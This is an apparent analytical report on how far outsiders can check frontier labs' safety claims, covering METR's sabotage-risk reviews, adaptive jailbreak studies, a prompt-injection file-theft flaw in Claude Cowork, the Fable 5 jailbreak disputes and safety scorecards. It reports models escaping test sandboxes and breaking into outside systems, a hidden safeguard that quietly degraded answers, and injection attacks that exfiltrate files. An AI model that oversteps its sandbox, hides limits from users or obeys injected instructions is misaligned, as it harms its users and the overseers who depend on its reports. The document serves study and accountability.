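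Another control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that files as large as the weights take a long time to copy. For example, if the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were 10 gigabytes an hour, copying them would take 100 hours, which would give staff time to notice. In May 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and expected them to become tight enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult.

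| Claim | Evidence | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Most attackers would fail to steal the weights | Descriptions of selected controls, from a set of more than 100 new ones | Whether the controls sound sensible, but not how well they work |
| Security has enough staff | 5.2% of employees, against an expected 5–10% | Nothing beyond the figure, which includes "security-adjacent" roles |
| The security programme follows industry standards | Certifications such as ISO 27001 | That outside auditors assessed the programme, though not against this particular threat |
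| Outsiders reviewed the design of the controls | A mention of audits that led to "important suggestions" | Neither the suggestions nor what Anthropic did about them |

There is much less evidence for the company's security controls than for the classifiers. The report describes simulated attacks on the company but doesn't give their results. Some secrecy is justified, because details of a company's defences would help attackers more than they would help most readers. But the deployment report relies on these controls to dismiss two of its seven routes to a weapon, so part of its argument rests on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

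### What redaction removes

Redaction means removing text from the public version of a document. Anthropic gives three reasons for it in the deployment report: protecting company secrets, withholding information that could help attackers, and holding back unfinished analysis.

The first reason serves the company's interests and the second protects everyone, but readers can't tell from a general notice which one explains a particular gap. An appendix shows the most important gap. Anthropic's policy requires a "compelling case" that the company has mapped out the threats, and the appendix entry for that requirement reads "Details of our threat models are internal only". According to the companion report, publishing the details might encourage people to attempt what they describe. Anthropic also doesn't publish its documentation of how the standard is met when a partner company hosts the model.

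In later reports, some redactions cover more than a sentence or a figure. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists an item called "[Appendix redacted]", so readers know only that it exists. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes a more troubling case from the August report. Anthropic had asked its model Claude Mythos 5 to check a draft for omissions. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic had given it access to internal messages and documents that the public can't read. According to its review, one incident that Anthropic had redacted in full was among the most informative about alignment, and Anthropic could have published an abstract version. Anthropic published this criticism and called it fair.

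### METR reads the whole argument

An outside reviewer with access to the redacted text can fill some of the gap. Anthropic tried this in October 2025 with a practice document, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. They based this conclusion on three general claims about the model's abilities and goals and on an analysis of nine specific paths to harm. No release depended on the report, because Opus 4 had not reached the capability level at which Anthropic expected to need one.

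For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, read the full report, a draft of an internal review, samples of test data, and internal evidence about the model's capabilities. It also asked Anthropic to confirm or deny each of the statements that its judgment would depend on. To catch misstatements, METR wanted to ask employees who had not seen the company's answers about the same points. By publication it had interviewed only one, and found no substantial inconsistency.

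METR asked whether training had influenced the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers, which matters because testers use that reasoning as evidence. Anthropic first called the influence negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated, found that the influence might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Readers of the public version could not have discovered this. An earlier version of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine minor and three significant ones, and METR considered none of them serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

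METR agreed that the overall risk was low and accepted Anthropic's assessment of all nine paths. Its main objections were to the reasoning. It thought Anthropic was overconfident that its tests and monitoring would have revealed dangerous goals. It also found that, mainly for two of the paths, Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions. METR accepted the conclusion partly because of its experience with earlier models and Opus 4's limited capabilities, so its agreement is not a full endorsement of Anthropic's argument.

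METR also confirmed that the public version marked every redaction, and it found the redactions justified on balance. The only ones that affected its assessment concerned the differences between Opus 4 and its neighbouring models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic added a public account of what it had shared about those differences. Readers have to trust METR about the other redactions, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to hide a problem.

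The review also had limits. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into the models. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let Anthropic read the review before publication, although Anthropic changed nothing.

METR has since reviewed other Anthropic reports. For its March review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five redacted passages and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its Risk Report, Anthropic rated the risk from AI systems that automate research and development as very low. The section on this risk was five pages long, compared with 45 pages on sabotage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the section did not adequately support the rating, though this does not mean the risk was high. METR (2026) also issued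 an updated review and expected Anthropic to revise the public text.

Anthropic still has a good deal of control over when outside reviews of its risk reports happen. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, has been able to request one and must approve the reviewers. According to The Next Web, the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

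### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic kept its rating of sabotage risk at "very low but not negligible" in February 2026, although one of the reasons for it had weakened. The earlier pilot report relied partly on Opus 4 being unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. In February, Anthropic described Opus 4.6 as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at many tasks that would take a human specialist hours. In a later report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

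In August, Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misalignment to "low". According to The Next Web, the company cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations". Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists several such incidents from July and August, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems or the live internet during tests.

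Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. Raising it anyway was a reasonable response to surprises. If nothing in a company's arguments suggested that such incidents were coming, the company should trust those arguments less, even if it can't yet find the faulty step. Some senior staff opposed the higher rating, according to the Claude model's review of the draft.

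Readers can see that the rating rose from "very low" to "low", but can't tell whether Anthropic thinks the risk doubled or rose tenfold. The pilot report gives no probability because its authors did not understand the paths to harm well enough to agree on one.

The August report also corrected the February rating for chemical and biological weapons, from very low to low. Anthropic had discovered that its biological classifiers had not run for eleven months on the platforms where contractors chat with its models. In 2025 it had promised to check that its safeguards worked consistently across its products, but the February report did not consider these platforms. The error came from the argument's assumption that the classifiers were switched on, not from any test result.

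In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) called the August document a "moderately positive update overall", assuming that Anthropic was not "silently omitting the worst of it". A rating that never changed would be harder to trust than one that is revised often.

### Release decisions that rest on safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also bars deployment of a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, safeguards must meet this standard during development too. The word "sufficiently" leaves as much room for judgment as Anthropic's "significant obstacles". An internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

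On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards for release. Two weeks earlier, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) had reported that the company considered its safety rules outdated and was rewriting them. OpenAI was therefore making its first decision at this level while changing the rules for such decisions.

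OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, covers safeguards during research, internal use and public release. Most press reports on it describe the measures rather than how well they work. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), reported that training takes place without an internet connection and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. It also reported that, in research work, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

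That figure concerns only the last step. A model may have been misbehaving for hours before anyone gives the instruction, so how long detection takes matters at least as much. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI monitors most internal and external uses of its models, including all internal uses that involve tools. But a monitor can cover every conversation and still miss most of the harmful ones, so to judge the monitoring, readers would also need the share of planted or known incidents that it caught and the number of false alarms.

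Anthropic's most recent decision was instead to pause the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). The pause costs Anthropic sales, so it is better evidence that the company takes its safeguards seriously than a statement accompanying a launch would be. Anthropic will again judge for itself whether the filters have improved enough. If it published a target before resuming releases, such as a maximum success rate for a named team of attackers, outsiders could compare its decision with the results.

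## Outside attacks, incidents and corrections after release

Labs control their own reports but not the evidence that outsiders gather. Academics attack published defences, security companies look for vulnerabilities in products, and customers complain when something doesn't work as promised. This evidence is patchy because outsiders can test only what they can access, some of them sell security products, and the lab often holds the records needed to check their claims.

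### Studies of defences under attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each defence. The originally published attack success rates for most of the defences were near zero, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Several of the paper's authors work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so these labs almost certainly know about the result.

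*Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, tested whole models instead. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each faced 21 scenarios. An attacking model read their replies and changed its approach, for up to 15 rounds. In the first round, attacks succeeded 0–1% of the time. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded 8.3% of the time against Opus 4.6, 11.1% against GPT-5.4 and, apparently, 19.0% against Gemini.

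Some of that increase would have occurred without adaptation, because 15 independent rounds at 1% each would give about 14%. To isolate the effect of adaptation, the researchers would need to test an attacker that makes 15 attempts and ignores the replies. The distinction matters little to someone reading a system card, though, because a real attacker can both repeat and adapt.

Jain and colleagues found up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks with three attacking models together as with the best one alone. This is a reason for caution about results from a single automated attacker, such as Gray Swan's Shade or OpenAI's GPT-Red.

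The ranking of the defending models also changed from scenario to scenario. In one scenario, attacks worked 60% of the time against Opus 4.6 and 7% against each of the other two models. The 945 published transcripts come to 15 per model and scenario, so these rates are 9 and 1 out of 15. The samples are small and the researchers probably picked a striking example, but the confidence intervals don't overlap. A company choosing between models would learn more from the scenarios closest to its own use than from the averages.

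The testing company Promptfoo found an even steeper rise for GPT-5.2. According to VentureBeat, jailbreaks in Promptfoo's tests succeeded 4.3% of the time at baseline and 78.5% in multi-turn conversations. OpenAI's card for the model has no equivalent figures.

None of these rates is an estimate for a lab's full product. Nasr and colleagues attacked individual research defences, while labs combine several layers. In the ICML benchmark, the defending model treated every message as a fresh interaction, so it couldn't detect that the same attacker had already tried 14 times. A deployed service can detect repeated attempts and suspend the account. But a product also has parts that such studies leave out, including stored files, connected accounts and an environment for running code, any of which can have flaws.

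### The data theft flaw in Claude Cowork

In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent that helps people with everyday work on their own files. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an indirect prompt injection could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker without the user's approval. VentureBeat reported that the attack worked with both Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time.

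Gray Swan's test had already shown that persistent attackers could often fool Opus 4.5. Anthropic had also warned users about prompt injection and advised them not to give Cowork access to sensitive files. Anthropic could therefore fairly say it had disclosed the general risk.

The specific flaw is harder to excuse because it was reportedly known before Cowork existed (The Decoder, *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch*). It lay in how Anthropic isolated the environment where Claude runs code. According to Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026), researchers had first detected it in Claude Code in October 2025, and PromptArmor complained that Anthropic had acknowledged the flaw without fixing it. After the new report, Anthropic began changing Cowork's virtual machine to restrict access to files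 (Apostol, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*).

The warning to users was also a weak safeguard. Simon Willison objected that it wasn't fair to tell people who aren't programmers to look out for "suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection". That seems right, particularly when the company knows of a vulnerability it could fix itself.

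Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 reports how often an attacker can fool the model, while the isolation flaw in Cowork determined what an attacker could take once the model was fooled. VentureBeat treated the two as the same vulnerability. They are related, but the card's attack success rates are for a later model, and even a very low rate would not have revealed the isolation flaw.

Microsoft had a similar problem with its similarly named Copilot Cowork. *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (Willison, 2026) describes how the agent could email its own user without asking for approval, and how opening such a message could leak the user's files to an attacker. Google also relies partly on asking users to confirm risky actions in Gemini, and the Microsoft case shows how hard it is to list such actions in advance.

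### Break-ins during the labs' own tests

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models they were testing had broken into outside organisations. These were failures of testing rather than flaws in a product. The Record reported that OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Hugging Face was the first to tell the public about the attack, and OpenAI confirmed five days later that it was responsible.

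During an exercise, Anthropic's models reached the internet through a connection left open by mistake and treated the real systems they found there as part of the exercise. US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for the logs and wrote, after its reply of 24 August, that the company had not released them. He had also asked how often in the past year a model deployed inside Anthropic had acted outside its authorised container, and considered that question unanswered too. Without such a count, outsiders can't tell how rare these incidents are.

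### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

In October 2026, AI agents run by a security startup called Cathedral got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through third-party business software. Four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the startup a few months earlier, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents were working under an Anthropic programme that lets outsiders test the company's security. Cathedral's draft report lists pay details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models among the things they reached.

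Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a limited set of sales, HR and IT systems. It said the agents never reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, adds that the systems contained some business contacts and basic user account records. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix.

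Cathedral said its agents needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic said Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into software that Anthropic had built itself. Both accounts can be true if the 12 hours cover only the route that worked. Leaving out the failed days makes the defences look weaker than they were, but a real intruder would also have moved from the stronger target to the weaker one.

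The two companies also disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Cathedral called it evidence of a severe gap between new attack capabilities and the defences around America's most sensitive technology. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications, had not fully followed the programme's rules and had not disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral maintained that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Both companies have an interest in how the intrusion is seen, since Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government and Anthropic benefits if the intrusion seems minor.

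At the Washington Post's invitation, Alex Stamos, the chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft. 凤凰网 reports that he considered the problem significant and thought that managing outside software is hard for every company, but that Anthropic could have done better. Settling the remaining questions would require comparing the records of Cathedral's agents with Anthropic's access logs, and each company holds its own.

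*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The statement leaves open how much activity the monitoring missed. Anthropic also says it has no evidence that anyone else exploited the flaws, but this is less reassuring because an intruder the monitoring missed would leave no such evidence.

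Anthropic has argued that most attackers would fail to steal its model weights. The intrusion doesn't refute this, because Cathedral didn't reach the weights, and neither side's account makes clear whether it tried. But outsiders had seen almost no test results for Anthropic's internal security before the intrusion, which showed that a small company could read internal messages about the models.

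### Two disputed jailbreaks of Fable 5

In the June 2026 card for Fable 5, Anthropic judged that breaking the model's cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Two outside claims challenged this soon after the release on 9 June.

One jailbreak claim came from a person known online as Pliny the Liberator, who is known for jailbreaking AI models. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported that Pliny claimed to have got useful information from Fable 5 on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives, and published screenshots. Anthropic replied that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said that Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but that the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse had held. It also said that the answers gave no real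 help to an attacker. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction on cyberattacks "was bypassed within days".

Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Later that month, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks broadly, as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and placed those reported so far for Fable 5 in a "minor category". Refusal training is one of the safeguards, so talking a model out of its refusals counts as a jailbreak in this broad sense. By that definition, Pliny may well have found a jailbreak, though not a dangerous one.

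The other claim came from Amazon researchers, who reported that they had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July.

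At first, the public couldn't tell which jailbreak was at issue. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) connected the order with the UK AI Security Institute, whose red team lead had announced "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak. It also cited a Wall Street Journal report that pointed to Amazon. Accounts of the talks conflict as well. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive had declined a White House request to fix or withdraw the model. Axios's *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said that the government gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without providing details of the threat.

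Anthropic privately showed the research paper to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and has advised the US government. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. The researchers had used code with publicly known or deliberately planted vulnerabilities, and Fable 5 had done routine defensive work on it. Turning the results into test scripts had taken several manual steps. She concluded that this was not a bypass, and that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, but she told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

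Anthropic also tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for the researchers. Three models it considers less capable, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. This comparison is the right kind of test, but Anthropic's later review of Trajectory Labs' sessions with Fable 5.1 didn't include one. The Fable 5 result is strong evidence that the Amazon researchers got nothing new from the model. It is weaker evidence about their technique, because the vulnerabilities were known or planted and the technique might yield something different on harder targets. Anthropic also doesn't report how many attempts or how much guidance each model had.

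Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. Moussouris was therefore right about the harm to defenders, but too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block the behaviour. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so, like other static test results, it doesn't show how well the classifier would block new ones. Anthropic adds that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's opinion matters because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which issued the export controls, but Anthropic's post gives that opinion only in the company's own words.

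Most of the remaining questions about the two claims have answers in somebody's files:

| Question | Evidence that would settle it | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Did Fable 5 write the answers, or did another model? | Complete session records | Anthropic for its own models; Pliny and Amazon for their sessions |
| Did the classifiers miss anything they should have blocked? | The classifiers' decisions on each request, and the rules they were meant to apply | Anthropic |
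| Would the answers help an attacker? | The full answers, compared with those of weaker models by experts whom neither side chose | Pliny, Amazon and Anthropic; the US government has also reviewed Amazon's evidence |
| Does the new classifier stop variations of the technique? | Adaptive tests by people outside Anthropic | Possibly CAISI |

Pliny could resolve some of the doubt by giving complete transcripts to a neutral expert, since screenshots don't show what came before and after. Anthropic's apps notify users when another model has answered, so a complete transcript might also show which model gave each answer. But only Anthropic can show what its classifiers did. It told SecurityWeek that a wider review of recent use had found no successful circumvention that produced dangerous content. If the review relied on the same classifiers to find attacks, however, it would have missed any that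 they had missed.

### A hidden safeguard and its replacement

Users, not attackers, forced the quickest change to Fable 5. The model had openly applied safeguards against cyber and biological misuse. It also had one against helping others build frontier AI models, for example by working on training infrastructure. Anthropic worried that such help would speed up other developers who might not have adequate safeguards. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that this safeguard made the model's answers worse and that users were not told.

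Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected mainly to the secrecy and to Anthropic's power over its competitors. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to a research tool in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and thought it supported the argument that labs use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic could still use its best model for frontier research while weakening it for everyone else.

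A hidden safeguard also undermines outside testing. If a model does badly on an AI research task, an independent tester can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or Anthropic has reduced it. Testers could have the same doubt about results in neighbouring fields, because they don't know exactly where the safeguard applies.

The day after the release, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and said it would make the safeguard visible. Anthropic's apps now send requests that trigger it to a Claude Opus model and notify the user. The API, which developers use to build on the model, blocks these requests by default and returns a reason. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the classifiers.

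Anthropic deserves some credit, because the critics learned of the safeguard from its own card. But the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document, and the launch publicity had presented the safeguards as a reason to trust the model.

### What the changelog records

The Fable 5 card opens with a changelog. On 11 June, Anthropic listed several small corrections, including figures labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable", and said it had rewritten the description of the AI development safeguard throughout the card. It kept some of the earlier context in the chapter on model welfare and removed a footnote about the first version from another part of the card.

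The entry records that the safeguard changed and now triggers a fallback, but omits that the first version was invisible to users, which was the reason for the criticism. Someone who reads only the changelog could take the change for a technical refinement. Listing changes is good practice, but labs also need to keep old versions of a card available so readers can check what they were originally told.

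Anthropic made a second set of corrections on 25 June. The executive summary had rated the risk from misalignment "low", while the detailed section rated it "very low", and Anthropic changed the summary to match. The summary, which is the part of the card that most people read, had misstated one of the main conclusions for 16 days. The mistake made the model look riskier, so Anthropic had nothing to gain from it, but it suggests that nobody had carefully compared the summary with the analysis before publication. In August, Anthropic raised its company-wide rating to "low" for other reasons. A reader who compares only the original June summary with the August one would miss this increase, because both say "low".

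Corrections don't always appear in the document that contained the error. Anthropic used its September card for Fable 5.1 to correct the mislabelled "without thinking" results from earlier cards, so anyone quoting an attack success rate from an older card should check the newer ones first.

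## Scorecards and reporting standards

Comparing a lab's documents with a rival's can help readers see what the lab could have reported but didn't. If one lab publishes attack success rates with and without safeguards, the others can't easily argue that such figures are impossible to produce or too dangerous to share.

### Three cards in early 2026

After Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, VentureBeat compared the model's system card with what OpenAI and Google had published about GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Anthropic gave success rates for prompt injection attacks on each surface (such as coding or computer use), for 1 to 200 attempts, and with safeguards on and off. OpenAI gave benchmark scores without breaking them down by surface or number of attempts. Google called Gemini 3 its "most secure model yet" and described improvements over earlier models, but gave no absolute success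 rates for attacks.

This comparison works because anyone can check whether a lab published a rate, even though the labs' figures come from different tests and don't compare well.

VentureBeat's comparison is weaker on outside red teaming. Its table names the organisations that tested Anthropic's and Google's models, but for GPT-5.2 it gives a count of more than 400 testers. The article's text attributes that count to the system card for the original GPT-5. Neither the names nor the count shows how much testing each model received.

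A table of what cards contain can also miss what a lab has stopped publishing. Anthropic, for example, dropped its measure of direct prompt injection, arguing that indirect injection matters more to businesses. VentureBeat found the reasoning sound but pointed out that the change makes it harder to compare one year with the next.

### The comparison by November

OpenAI has since closed part of the gap. It added prompt injection results to the GPT-5.6 card on 3 August, as TechRepublic reported, and its September card for GPT-6 Astra goes further. In one jailbreak test, OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, half of them from an attacker that had supplied no training data, and published 95% confidence intervals. In another, the attacker adapted over several turns, and the model passed only if it withstood every attempt the attacker was allowed. OpenAI ran both tests without the safeguards it uses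 in production, so readers can't tell how much protection those add.

The card also includes results from Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's September card for Fable 5.1 gives a rate of 1.0% for the same number of attempts. The ratio of the two labs' rates isn't reliable, because OpenAI's version had 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's had 1,804, and the safeguards may not have been equivalent. But this is the closest that two labs' own cards have come to reporting the same test, because both labs used the same outside company's benchmark.

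Google's cards have changed less. Google DeepMind's July card, *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, mentions continuing work on jailbreak resistance but gives no figure for it, and refers readers to an earlier card for its evaluation approach. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a change of −3.1% in text safety compared with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A relative result like this can convey little. If the figure is in percentage points, violations could have fallen from 4% to 0.9% or from 40% to 36.9%.

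For Gemini 4 Argon, Google published a model card and a separate safety and security report. On 23 November, however, the list on Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page had no entry for Gemini 4 Carbon or for Gemini 4 Neon, which Google had released five days earlier.

| Lab | Early 2026 | July to September 2026 | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: rates by surface, for up to 200 attempts, with and without safeguards | Fable 5.1: the same kinds of breakdown, plus how often an older model answered | Fable 5.2: the card has its own section on prompt injection |
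| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: benchmark scores only | GPT-6 Astra: an overall injection rate for up to 15 attempts, and jailbreak results by number of attempts | GPT-6.2: the card reports a fall in jailbreak resistance |
| Google | Gemini 3: improvements over earlier models | Gemini 3.6 Flash: jailbreak resistance mentioned without a figure | Gemini 4: card and separate report for Argon, no card listed for Carbon or Neon by 23 November |

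### The AI Safety Index

Scorecards turn such comparisons into grades. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, covers nine companies. The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, and seven outside experts in AI and its governance assigned the grades.

The evidence came mostly from public documents, benchmark results and news reports up to 3 June. The institute also sent each company a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the domain grades to get the overall score.

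| Company | Overall (score) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
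| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

In one place the index gives OpenAI a C+ instead of a C. The C fits better, because a C+ is worth 2.3 and the index rounds the other companies' scores down. Small differences between scores mean little, because individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how far the reviewers disagreed.

The risk assessment domain covers much of the evidence in system cards, including tests of dangerous capabilities, outside testing before release and bug bounties. The reviewers found that almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety evaluations. Some developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, pay their outside testers, and other companies say little about whether testers may publish freely. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint". That seems harsh given METR's reviews of Anthropic's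 risk reports, although METR checked the company's arguments rather than auditing its tests.

The index includes less information about safeguards themselves. It covers benchmark results and whether a company prevents customers from removing a model's protections through further training. It doesn't include a grade for how well companies protect their model weights, because they rarely disclose enough. The institute also acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor safety practice. A company can therefore get an F because it does nothing or because it doesn't disclose what it does.

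Some indicators reflect the institute's own agenda. Two of the ten information-sharing indicators are whether a company completed the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence development. Reasonable people can disagree about that prohibition, and a company's position on it doesn't measure how openly the company reports jailbreaks.

The index's evidence also predates the cards for Fable 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4, so its grades are a poor guide to the documents that labs publish now.

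The institute also draws on narrower scorecards, such as the one from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' published safety frameworks. It uses SaferAI's indicators but leaves the grading to its own panel.

### What a report should contain

Grades would be easier to defend if every lab reported the same items. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose such a list for any report on the evaluation of an AI system, whether the developer or an outsider wrote it. Throughout the report, evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and acknowledge limitations. They should also cover six subjects:

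- who did the testing, with their expertise and background
- what they tested, and what would make the result out of date
- how they tested it and how to interpret the scores
- what access they had to the system, and how much time, money and computing power
- how the testers were chosen and who paid them
- who reviewed the work, and how readers can get errors corrected

The information can go into an existing system card, so labs wouldn't need to write another document.

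Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 against the list, giving each item 0 if it was missing, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The scores reflect how thoroughly each report covered an item, not how good the tests were.

| Item | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was tested | 1.25 |
| How | 1.15 |
| Justifications | 1.10 |
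| Review | 1.10 |
| Who did the testing | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| Choice and payment of testers | 0.15 |

The overall average was 0.86, or 43% of the maximum. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing on access and resources, and 17 had nothing on how the testers were chosen or paid. The three reports that scored above 0 on that last item came from developers, Cohere and Google. The seven reports by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute all scored 0 on it, so outside authorship alone is not enough to show that the work was independent.

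Reporting also varied within companies. The average scores of four Google documents ranged from 0.56 to 1.44, the highest of all 20. The sample is small, now old, and mixes short model cards with long technical papers, so it is weak evidence about today's cards. Staufer and colleagues also examined 21 laws, company policies and other governance frameworks, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting, which left labs with few outside rules to follow.

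A recent test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows why the item on access matters. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity group several versions of the model on 26 October, some with full production safeguards and some without. An early version with the biological classifiers switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request in that test. The versions with production safeguards had refused throughout. If SecureBio had seen only those versions, it could have reported a perfect result and missed how rarely the early model refused on its own.

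SecureBio also reports that it sent preliminary findings after four days and its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. Readers can judge from these dates how much time the testers had, which they can't do for many of the tests in labs' own cards.

Samadi (2026), in *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation*, offers a tool for readers instead of a template for evaluators. It rates a published safety claim from 0 to 4 in eight categories, whose weights add up to 100:

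| Category | Weight |
|---|---|
| What the claim covers | 10 |
| Who could cause harm, and how | 12 |
| Evidence about capabilities | 14 |
| Thresholds and what follows from crossing them | 12 |
| Safeguards and remaining risk | 18 |
| Who judged the evidence and who can challenge it | 12 |
| Transparency, redactions and uncertainty | 10 |
| Monitoring and revision | 12 |

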